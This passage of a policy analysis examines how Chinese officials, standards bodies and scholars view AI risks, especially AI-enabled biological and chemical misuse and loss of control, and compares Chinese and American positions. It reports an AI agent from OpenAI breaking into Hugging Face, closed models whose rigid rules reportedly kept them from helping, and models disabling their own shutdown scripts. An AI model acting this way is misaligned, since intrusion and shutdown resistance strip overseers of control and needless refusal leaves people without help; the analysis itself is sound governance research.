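TC260 says more plainly in version 3.0 that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot send a fix to every copy. In the same paragraph, it criticises closed models because their makers alone design the safeguards, outsiders can hardly audit them, and users cannot adjust them.

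*智启新潮护安澜* (2026), a commentary in the magazine *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), illustrates why some in China regard open models as a defence. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. According to the commentary, rigid safety rules prevented American closed models from helping, and the company resolved the crisis with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agent was one of its own models. Officials who accept this account have a security reason, as well as a commercial one, to resist broad limits on open release.

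**Catastrophic risk.** In version 3.0 of its framework, TC260 calls for research into "consensus norms" for dealing with AI's catastrophic risks. It also adds threats to human survival and development to the list of harms that require timely action, which in version 1.0 covered national security, the public interest and individual rights. These changes bring the framework closer to the scientists' joint statements, although TC260 calls innovation its first priority, as it did in version 1.0.

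TC260's system for ranking risks may not suit weapons misuse. It grades an AI application by how intelligent it is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Wide use is a sensible measure of the risk from fraud or biased decisions, but a single capable person with an obscure biological AI model could be more dangerous than millions of people with an ordinary chatbot. Regulators who adapt the system to biology would need to give breadth of use much less weight.

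In state television's report on 3.0, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's technical centre said that China still had to fill gaps in the routine professional testing of safeguards. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies test their own models, third parties check the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. Such a system could cover dangerous biological and chemical capabilities if officials chose to include them.

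### The CAC briefing and the foreign ministry's answer

On 1 September 2026, two weeks before the release of 3.0, the CAC held a press briefing at which Wang Lihong, a deputy head of its cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five kinds of AI risk. They appear in 太原新闻网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), a local news site's copy of the state television report:

- Technical weaknesses, such as opaque reasoning and bias, that developers cannot fully remove.
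- Sudden gains in capability, which make cyberattacks easier and bring signs of "extreme" loss of control.
- New kinds of application, especially agents with wide access to a user's computer.
- Misuse and malicious use, which affect public order and ethics.
- "Technological hegemony", meaning export controls and other measures by certain countries.

Wang discussed biology under misuse, between harmful online content and lost jobs. Wang said that AI lowers the barrier to entering fields of high ethical risk, such as biology and genetics, and could lead to breaches of research ethics. In the reported remarks, Wang did not mention weapons, terrorists or pathogens. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* headlined its report "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". Western specialists often use "AIxBio", shorthand for the intersection of AI and biology, when they discuss weapons,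 so an English reader could easily assume that Wang had warned about them.

The lower barrier to entry that Wang described is what uplift means in practice. It is also what worries weapons specialists, but Wang linked it to a different harm. The wording came from 2.0, where TC260 had dealt with biology and genetics in two places, once as a matter of research ethics and once in the passage on terrorists and weapons. At the briefing, Wang used the version about ethics.

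The choice may affect who responds. If the danger is unethical research, the natural remedies are ethics reviews and laboratory rules. Those would do little about someone outside the research system who wants to cause harm, and most proposals for an international agreement are mainly about such people.

Wang also complained that certain countries had used their influence over public opinion to produce false test reports on large models and smear other countries' technology. Governments that want to check each other's models will have to deal with this suspicion, because a foreign finding that a Chinese model gives dangerous biological advice could look like another smear.

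Two weeks later a reporter asked the foreign ministry how China assessed the risk that people might use AI to make biological weapons, and invited it to say more about American executives' calls for slower AI development. Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026) reports the reply of the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun. He said that China took all AI risks very seriously and was working to prevent misuse and keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. He pointed to the release of Framework 3.0 the day before and said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, but he did not mention biological weapons.

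Spokespeople often answer specific questions with general policy, so the reply does not show that the ministry dismisses the danger. But TC260 had described terrorists using AI to make biological weapons a year earlier, and Guo could have quoted that description. Whether the ministry did not have the passage in mind or preferred not to repeat it to reporters, the warning had not become part of what Chinese diplomats routinely say about AI.

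### Chemicals in the arms control white paper

In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the central government pointed out the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both peaceful uses and uses in weapons. Concordia AI believes this was the first policy document issued directly by the central government to do so. The white paper carries more political authority than TC260's framework but covers less. The government discussed nuclear and biological weapons in other sections, but did not identify AI as a danger there.

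In the white paper's passage on military AI, the government also called for human control of weapon systems and for efforts to "mitigate proliferation risks". That phrase could equally refer to the spread of military AI or to AI that helps people make other weapons, so it adds little to the sentence on chemicals.

The government said in the white paper that it had recently held a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the international body that implements the CWC. This may help explain why the government mentioned chemicals but not pathogens. The OPCW is a permanent organisation with inspectors, and it can propose workshops that Chinese officials can then report. The BWC has no comparable body. If this explanation is right, the government's silence on AI and biology reflects the lack of such a body more than a judgement that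 biological misuse matters less.

CAICT's 2025 ranking of AI risks favoured harms that current systems already cause and left out CBRN misuse. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), written mainly for businesses that build and use AI, says in its preface that companies urgently need a systematic plan of action because AI risks have become more complex and harder to test for.

CAICT's published test results also focus on everyday problems. The ChinAI newsletter's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that CAICT's safety benchmark once included topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". However, the results CAICT published in May 2025 covered only hallucinations. In the hallucination tests in its risk report, all fifteen models made false statements more than 10% of the time. A company that relies on these publications for guidance will learn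 much more about false statements than about dangerous capabilities.

### What China's leaders have said

Chinese leaders have become more willing to talk about AI risk since 2025, and their main concern has been control. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared unchecked international competition in AI to a "gray rhino", a danger that is likely and visible but neglected. He said that a driver needs working brakes before accelerating on a motorway, and promised that China would not compete recklessly. Ding is one of the Party's seven most senior leaders and heads its science and technology commission, according to AI Safety in China.

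In June 2026, Premier Li Qiang warned the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Dalian that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments were slow to regulate AI, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). He also spoke of job disruption, security threats and ethical failures.

The following month Xi Jinping attended China's main AI conference, in Shanghai, for the first time. In his speech he asked how people should live with machines that think, how to guarantee safety when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep pace when technology challenges ethics, and how to share the benefits as the gap between countries widens. MIRI quotes his call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent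 abuse and malicious use.

TC260 took up the speech within two months in 3.0, which says it seeks answers to Xi's four questions and repeats his list of measures almost word for word in its principle on preventing loss of control. This shows how a leader's general phrase becomes an instruction to technical bodies. Xi had named loss of control as a risk, but not biological or chemical weapons, which also helps explain why loss of control is prominent in 3.0.

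At a Politburo study session in early 2026, Xi listed several new risks, including technology that escapes control, ethical failures and the abuse of data. On his visit to Washington that September, he called for joint efforts against the misuse of AI, as Lee recorded. "Misuse" could include biological weapons, but also fraud, deepfakes and political rumours.

When the Politburo reviewed the national security strategy in November 2021, it called for stronger governance of biosecurity, cybersecurity, data security and AI security. It listed biosecurity and AI security separately, which suggests why AI-assisted biological misuse has no obvious place in the Party's thinking. The subject belongs to both categories, and officials responsible for one may leave it to those responsible for the other.

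**Chen Yixin's essay.** Chen, the minister of state security, published a much more detailed account in *China Cyberspace* on 13 September 2026. One might expect the head of an intelligence service to discuss terrorists and weapons. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) sets out his six categories:

| Category | Chen's main examples |
|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, mass-produced rumours and "cognitive warfare" by hostile forces |
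| Cyberattack and defence | Models that find software flaws and link them into attacks |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign intelligence services gathering data; Chinese users entering sensitive material into foreign AI products |
| Technological monopoly | Export restrictions, control of industry standards and closed models |
| Social governance | Biased algorithms, poisoned data and unclear responsibility for automated decisions |
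| Military struggle | AI for intelligence, decisions and target recognition, with the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran as an example |

None of Chen's six categories is about biological or chemical misuse. In *2026*, a post introducing an English translation, Cowhig (2026) summarised the ministry as warning that AI "can be used to create weapons". But Chen's category on military struggle is about which army can sense, judge and strike most precisely, so reading the summary as a warning about bioterrorism would go beyond what it says.

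Chen made the same kind of argument about cyberattacks that TC260 had made about weapons. He wrote that new models greatly reduce the skill and money an attacker needs, citing two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He clearly accepts that AI can give dangerous abilities to people who previously lacked them. Cyberattacks were probably easier for him to discuss because there were recent, well-known examples, including models from a rival country.

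Three days later, China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) presented the essay to English readers as a call to quickly create a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. Such a system could cover biological misuse, but Chen puts political security first among his categories, which suggests his ministry would want the system to deal with threats to political security soonest.

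### The United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization

In his answer about biological weapons, Guo also described the kind of agreement China prefers. He said that governing AI required "true multilateralism", in which all countries take part, and that a few countries or companies could not devise an effective solution alone. He aimed the mention of companies at the American executives whose proposals the reporter had raised.

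The official lists of risks help explain this preference. Wang at the CAC and Chen at the ministry of state security both listed foreign export controls as a separate AI risk, and TC260 made the same complaint in versions 1.0 and 3.0 of its framework. In this view, the United States is already using national security to justify keeping advanced chips and software from China. Officials who hold this view would have good reason to distrust rules written by Washington and its allies, even rules against terrorism. Negotiations at the UN would give China more potential partners, particularly among developing countries that also want access to AI.

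In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi mentioned it again at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders later that year, but Concordia AI found its timetable, leadership and structure still unclear. Geopolitechs expected it to represent China and its partners internationally, including at the UN, and to replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety. By September 2026 TC260 was describing it in 3.0 as an "authoritative, open" platform for international cooperation, and 3.0 names no other organisation in that passage.

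China's preference for the UN makes some agreements on biological and chemical misuse easier for it to support than others. The BWC and CWC are open to every state, so China could support new work on AI under either treaty without changing its position on global AI governance. An agreement among the few countries that build the most capable models would be faster to negotiate, but it would look more like the arrangement that Guo rejected. China does not apply this preference rigidly, and in September 2026 it agreed to a separate AI dialogue with the United States.

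### How firmly officials have committed themselves on weapons

Chinese official texts contain a real but limited commitment to addressing biological and chemical misuse. TC260 described the danger in 2024 and explained it further in 2025, each time including at least one remedy that developers could apply. The central government then acknowledged the chemical danger in a formal policy statement. These texts appear to be more than a show for foreigners. Sheehan and Singer concluded that TC260 wrote version 2.0 mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, and TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event instead of at the UN meetings the following week.

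The people with the most power have not repeated the warning in the speeches and answers described above. The omission means little for Xi, Li and Ding, because leaders' speeches rarely go into such detail. Chen's essay is stronger evidence that the subject is a low priority, because it covers six categories and dozens of examples without repeating the warning. Guo's answer is stronger evidence still, because the question was about biological weapons.

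A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said Chinese leaders had put AI safety in general on the table but "haven't made up their mind on what they think of it". That seems true of their position on weapons too. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the passages on weapons and uncontrollable AI among the most important changes in 2.0 because they brought such extreme risks "into policy considerations". However, the government can consider a risk for years without making rules about it.

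A Chinese negotiator seeking a clause on AI and biological or chemical weapons could quote TC260 on both kinds of weapon and the central government on chemical weapons, without inventing a new policy. To show that China would make sacrifices for the clause, the negotiator would need stronger evidence, such as a mandatory test for dangerous biological capabilities or a statement from Xi that names the weapons.

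## Where Chinese and Western views agree and differ

TC260's description of terrorists learning from AI how to make weapons could appear in an American policy document. Two groups of researchers have compared what Chinese and American institutions and prominent people have written to see how far such similarities go. Their results are therefore a weaker guide to how China's views compare with Europe's.

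### What the document studies found

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, read 44 policy and company documents in the original languages, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They collected these in April 2024, including regulations, standards, draft laws by legal scholars, company white papers and the technical papers that accompany new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

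The researchers worked line by line, labelling 430 passages with the risk or governance method each discussed. Two of them then separately judged how far the two countries agreed on each topic, and settled any differences between their judgments by discussion. The team did not calculate how consistently different readers labelled the same text.

| Overlap | What the score means | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
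|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Most or all of the material agrees | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Some agreement, with important differences | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; poor robustness; models nobody can interpret | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
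| Weak | Most of the evidence shows different understandings or emphases | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

Siddiqui and colleagues placed biological and chemical misuse under dangerous capabilities, together with cyberattacks, mass persuasion and AI that copies itself. They rated overlap in that category as moderate overall, but found "quite strong overlap" on CBRN weapons alone. The Chinese evidence they cite for this is thin, consisting of the passage on biological and chemical weapons that TC260 later deleted from its draft and a set of CAICT tests in which hazardous chemicals were one of more than 20 items.

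TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework five months after the researchers collected their documents, so the Chinese side of the finding is now better supported. The American side needs redoing because 161 of its 189 passages came from federal executive documents, and President Trump has since revoked the most important of these, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

An earlier, less systematic study, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), searched for public statements with terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk", and gave priority to those by officials, senior academics and people likely to advise governments. It found experts in both countries who worried about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, and about systems that escape human control.

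The American examples include a warning from four senators that AI could one day help people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. None of the quoted Chinese statements mentions biological or chemical weapons. The search terms may partly explain this, since a Chinese text on terrorism or laboratory safety might not mention artificial general intelligence.

Neither study can show how common a view is. Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they would have found agreement on those risks even if most experts in both countries dismissed them. Siddiqui and colleagues used a broader set of documents, but 115 of their 241 Chinese passages came from company papers, and the draft laws in the set had no legal force. Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS meetings, and the study's stated purpose was to find common ground.

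Comparing texts also cannot show what either government would give up. Two countries may describe a danger in the same words even if only one tests for it.

### Weapons misuse

China and the United States agree most closely about who might misuse AI to make weapons. Documents from both countries describe terrorists or unskilled people gaining abilities they previously lacked. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore proposed that officials set up a special group to discuss how to keep advanced AI away from dangerous actors outside government.

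American fears extend beyond terrorists, however. The four senators named "foreign adversaries" before terrorists as possible misusers of AI, and many American officials would count China among those adversaries. The two governments can share a fear of terrorists, but not the American fear of misuse by the Chinese state.

China and the United States have also approached testing differently. CAICT's test covered forbidden content, with hazardous chemicals listed under "content security" alongside other legal violations such as gambling and pornography. Biden's order called for assessing uplift, meaning how much AI would add to what a person could already do with the internet, as well as how much the same AI would help defenders.

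Testing what a model says and testing whether it makes an attack easier can give opposite results for the same model. A model that refuses every question naming a toxic chemical would do well on a content test, but it could still help someone fix a failing laboratory procedure if each question looked harmless. Another model might fail the content test for repeating a dangerous paragraph from a public textbook, even though this makes an attack no easier. Chinese and American testers who both call a model safe might therefore mean different things.

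CAICT later renamed the content category after "bottom lines" or "red lines", and Siddiqui and colleagues saw growing convergence in what the two countries test. The difference in method is probably easier to overcome than a disagreement about whether the danger exists. In ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, one expert lists AI-enabled biosecurity threats among the urgent risks that much of the dialogue between the two countries has focused on.

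### Loss of control

Official Chinese language about loss of control over AI has moved closer to that of the American debate. Xi's speech at the 2026 World AI Conference was his first known use of the phrase "loss of control" about AI in particular, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech. DigiChina said it was still unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend.

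A stronger warning followed in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the journal warned that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may see the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and *Qiushi* did not call for slower development.

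Some people in Beijing think the danger is easier to handle. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, says the official response to a rogue AI could be as simple as cutting its power, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. The Chinese government is certainly more able than most to do the last two. But officials can cut the power only if they know where the system is running, and TC260's latest framework cites models that disabled their own shutdown scripts. Some Chinese officials therefore appear less confident in this response than the report suggests.

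Developers in the two countries talk differently about AI that builds better AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave this process as his first reason for slowing down, because it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". The difference is partly in presentation, since Amodei acknowledged that the same process had begun at Anthropic.

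### Political content and open models

Chinese rules differ most clearly from American ones on political content. In its guidance, TC260 told companies to suspend a user who entered illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. Its list of harmful content included incitement to subvert state power. Wasil and Durgin found nothing comparable in the American statements.

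The United States and China have used different criteria to decide which AI systems developers must report. Under Biden's executive order, developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained on biological sequence data. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower because even a fairly small one might be dangerous. In China, companies must register algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A specialist protein model with a few hundred users could easily fall outside that rule.

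Chinese and American concerns overlap on mass persuasion by AI. American companies list it as a dangerous capability, and Chinese regulators have long worried about algorithms that can mobilise the public. The two countries would still disagree about which speech to suppress. Negotiators of a weapons agreement would do better to keep tests for biological and chemical misuse separate from any wider list of forbidden content, because no American government is likely to sign a text that also protects the Chinese Communist Party from criticism.

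China's official position favours access to open-weight models. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative called for making AI technologies available to the public "under open-source terms". Some Chinese developers also defend openness on safety grounds. In its GLM-130B paper, Zhipu argued that including more people was a better defence against harm than restricting access.

Others worry more about who will own the technology. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widely shared post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for a small minority. He wanted the most advanced models to be open and cheap for everyone, and did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide this. Someone with these views would see limits on open release as part of the danger, even if the limits were meant only to prevent the misuse of pathogens.

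American and Chinese companies agree that outsiders should not steal the parameters of closed models. That agreement matters little for open models, whose developers release the parameters publicly.

### Who should make the rules

Both governments say they want international cooperation, but Siddiqui and colleagues found the statements too broad to show whether the two sides agreed on anything. More specific texts show a clear difference. China wants the United Nations to lead, whereas a 2024 American Senate bill proposed a coalition of "like-minded countries" to develop common standards. The network of AI safety institutes that Washington helped create did not include China.

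Amodei's proposal followed the American pattern. He wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate first and their governments to approach authoritarian ones afterwards, although he said the order need not be strict. A Chinese official could easily see this as an invitation to accept rules that others had already written.

*China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) argued that Beijing wants an equal role in setting standards. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it sees AI as a core part of its sovereignty.

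China's shift on climate policy suggests that this position can change. Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that Chinese policymakers reached a turning point on climate change in the late 2000s and now sincerely regard it as a serious danger. He thinks AI safety also has to become a domestic priority instead of a foreign demand. The parallel is imperfect, since Chinese industry has profited enormously from clean technology, and restrictions on dangerous AI offer no such obvious reward.

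### Is the Chinese debate about political control?

In September 2026 Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, offered a broader explanation for these differences. Lee argued that Americans are debating safety against speed, disagreeing about how quickly the most powerful models should improve while people's ability to test and secure them lags behind. In Lee's view, China's main debate is about control and speed. Officials want AI to spread quickly through the economy but worry that it will weaken the Party's hold over information, data and social order.

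Americans mostly argue about how fast companies should develop new models, while Chinese planners care at least as much about how fast people start using them. The Chinese government's "AI+" programme aims for new devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

Lee's best evidence is Chen Yixin's essay, which puts political security first. The minister called for stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and more Chinese technology, but did not ask anyone to slow down. On this view, political control makes rapid adoption acceptable, so control and speed support each other more often than safety and speed do in the American argument. Lee also found little sign in public military doctrine that China's armed forces want restraint.

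Several Chinese texts do not fit this description well. TC260 works under the CAC, which Lee places on the side of control, yet it has warned about terrorists with biological weapons and models that resist shutdown. Neither danger is mainly about censorship. The Party journal *Qiushi* wrote about human survival, and the World Internet Conference report proposed suspending risky experiments in an emergency. As early as 2024, an expert interviewed by the China Media Project said officials no longer saw AI governance mainly as a matter of managing public opinion.

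Lee anticipated part of this objection. Lee acknowledged that Chinese policy includes loss of control and the risks of AI in biology, but thought the people concerned with these risks had far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. The record so far supports that judgement. The CAC can keep a chatbot off the market for political reasons, while the warnings about weapons and human survival appear in voluntary guidance, expert reports and a theory journal. The argument is therefore more accurate about who holds power in China than about the range of Chinese ideas.

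The comparison may also oversimplify American views, because US disputes over AI are about power as well as safety. Trump and his officials discuss AI largely as a race with China, and they have fought with Anthropic over who decides how the government may use its models.

If Lee is right, limits on biological and chemical misuse are more likely than a slowdown. A state that wants to control information has its own reasons to stop models from explaining how to make a nerve agent, and China already requires companies to filter what their models produce. Unlike a slowdown, filtering a small body of dangerous knowledge would mostly not conflict with China's industrial plans.

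### The calls to slow down in September 2026

Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026. Besides self-improving AI, he cited the attack on Hugging Face by a group of OpenAI's agents. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

- Leading companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
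- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law or other rules stood in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

He said this meant taking enough time to make models safe, not halting training. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Altman also asked the government to help with international coordination.

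Amodei also wrote in the essay that a Chinese lead in AI would put the world in grave danger, and asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he also wanted action against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. Amodei wanted China's cooperation in the long run and American measures to hold it back in the meantime.

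Chinese officials and state media focused on this second set of demands. The commerce ministry took the essay as evidence that Washington wanted to dominate AI. As Stan pointed out, the ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as White House policy. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology policy, objected that Amodei wanted cooperation and containment at once. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

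The foreign ministry's reply is less clear than the English reports suggest. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) presents it as a response to the calls for a slowdown. In *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程*, a report for Chinese state television, 朱 and 王 (2026) wrote that the question was about American companies' claims that China's AI threatened the United States. The spokesperson's Chinese words were closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives" than to "fearmongering". He may have been objecting mainly to the portrayal of China as a threat, and he did not say that advanced AI was safe.

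The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, also acknowledged the danger that worried Amodei, but used it to argue against his policy. In an editorial, it called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) also quotes the newspaper's warning that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development".

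US President Donald Trump opposed restraint for nearly the opposite reason. According to AP's *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026), he wrote that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Vice President JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

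Trump thought the slowdown in the proposal would give away America's lead, and Beijing thought the chip controls in it would make that lead permanent.

Other Americans also criticised the plan or the president. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself when Anthropic was winning that competition. Vance, Karpf and the Chinese commentators all suspected that the companies would benefit from their own proposals, although they agreed on little else. Rahm Emanuel, a Democratic politician, accused Trump of falling asleep at the wheel, and members of Congress called for new rules.

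Chinese opinion also varied, though disagreement there is harder to see. Many of the policy specialists whom Zhuang and Sheehan described had not ruled out a slowdown. In the Jamestown Foundation's 2024 survey of students in Beijing, 43% opposed a worldwide six-month pause on large AI systems and 35% supported one. Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, said he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race" because other companies would carry on without him. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Wang (2026) argues that China's public debate is quiet because of state control, not popular consent, so the scarcity of protests against AI should not be taken as support for racing ahead.

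When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to talk about AI risks, but neither agreed to slow down. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same.

### Why agreement on a danger did not produce agreement on a remedy

By the end of September 2026, leading American companies, Chinese standards officials and the Global Times had all warned that people might lose control of AI. They still could not agree on a response, because a response, unlike a warning, benefits some parties and disadvantages others. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the Chinese side of the problem, asking what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help with safety while denying it advanced computing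 power.

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears Americans argue that America must slow down, that it cannot do so unless China does, and that China will not. People who reason this way end up opposing a policy they consider necessary. The claim that China will not slow down is the weakest of the three, because the proposal China rejected came with chip controls, and nobody has shown how it would respond to one without them.

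Measures against biological and chemical misuse could avoid much of this dispute. Developers can keep dangerous data out of training, and companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA. Neither measure requires the two countries to slow general AI development or settle the argument over chips. Restrictions on open-weight models would be harder to separate from the rivalry. Chinese companies compete with Anthropic and OpenAI partly by releasing their models' weights, so a rule against releasing the most dangerous models could hurt them more than it would hurt their American competitors.

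## The case that shared fear of misuse can support an agreement

A contagious pathogen does not stay in the country where someone releases it. A violent sect or a lone scientist could start a pandemic that killed people in both China and the United States. Neither government would gain from that, whereas in most military uses of AI, one country's loss may be the other's advantage.

Supporters of an agreement add that both countries have already renounced these weapons by joining the BWC and the CWC. Limits on AI would protect those bans without requiring either military to give up a weapon it openly seeks. Rival states have cooperated against comparable dangers before.

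Fear of misuse gives each country a reason to restrict its own models, but not yet a reason to seek an agreement. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue, Kyle Chan explains why acting alone would not be enough. American and Chinese companies make most of the world's best models, so if only one country restricts its models' outputs about pathogens and toxins, an attacker can use a model from the other. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" and proposes joint guidelines for cyber, chemical and biological outputs to prevent it. Synthetic DNA presents the same problem. According to ChinaTalk, China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, so customers rejected by American companies might order from China instead.

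The argument is weaker for chemical weapons. A nerve agent released in Shanghai would not spread to Chicago, so each country has less to fear from an attack on the other. Either could still be attacked, possibly by someone who used the other country's model. That gives them a common interest, but it is closer to a bargain in which each helps protect the other from separate attacks than to a joint defence against one threat to both.

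### Earlier cooperation between rivals

The closest Cold War parallel is the sharing of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union because an accidental or rogue launch would have endangered Americans too. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that earlier contact between experts helped make this possible. Without such contact, similar cooperation with China and Pakistan proved harder, even though other conditions tended to favour it.

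American officials hesitated to share better locks with Pakistan because they feared it would then keep its weapons at higher readiness. RAND sees a similar danger in AI, since a test that measures a model's skill at cyberattacks could also help someone train that skill. The locks were also unusually easy to share, because each government could fit them to its own weapons without letting the other inspect anything.

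Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to the same collection as Chan, looks instead to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. Zheng thinks these rules also kept the weapons from terrorists because governments controlled the critical materials, they had to regulate their own companies and institutions, and the major powers agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng doubts that the model transfers well to AI, which is cheap, commercial and easy to copy. Part of it might transfer to biology, though, because an attacker still needs DNA and equipment, which governments can control more easily than software.

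In a more recent example, from biology, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. Knight and Singer (2026) write in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* that the Chinese government first celebrated the work, then punished He after scientists around the world objected. It later outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that children inherit, and brought its rules closer to those of Europe and North America, "at least on paper". China can therefore adopt foreign safety norms without a treaty. But it acted after a scandal, and the first incident with an engineered pathogen could be the catastrophe that the rules should have prevented.

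### The argument in China

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), has developed this argument more fully than any other Chinese scholar. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, written just before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao (2026) warned that AI might give small groups or individuals biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. She concluded that neither China nor the United States would benefit from this.

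In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao proposed starting with "narrow, issue-specific areas where interests overlap and risks are clearly shared" rather than a grand bargain. She cited the hotlines and arms control agreements of the Cold War as evidence that enemies can manage a common danger. She believed such cooperation would slowly build the trust that larger agreements need.

By September, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) was calling misuse by non-state actors perhaps the most promising area, with cyberattacks and biological misuse as "logical starting points". Her detailed suggestions were about protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattack, marking AI-generated content and fighting fraud, and none was specific to biology. She also asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, so her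 narrow agenda depends on some restraint in the wider rivalry.

**Sun Chenghao**, also at CISS, starts from the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) wants to extend it to other nuclear powers and perhaps other strategic weapons, and to add more detailed rules about where AI may be used in nuclear systems. He separately lists AI-related biosecurity risks and help for terrorists among the problems that no country can solve alone, and says this approach could turn China and the United States from competitors into "co-risk bearers".

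Zheng connects the two subjects more directly, writing that the nuclear understanding was largely symbolic but showed that the two countries can agree about unacceptable risks. Zheng proposes similar red lines for AI, which other countries could later adopt. The comparison has a weakness, because leaders can promise to keep humans in charge of their own weapons, but keeping a promise about terrorists depends on what private companies and their users do.

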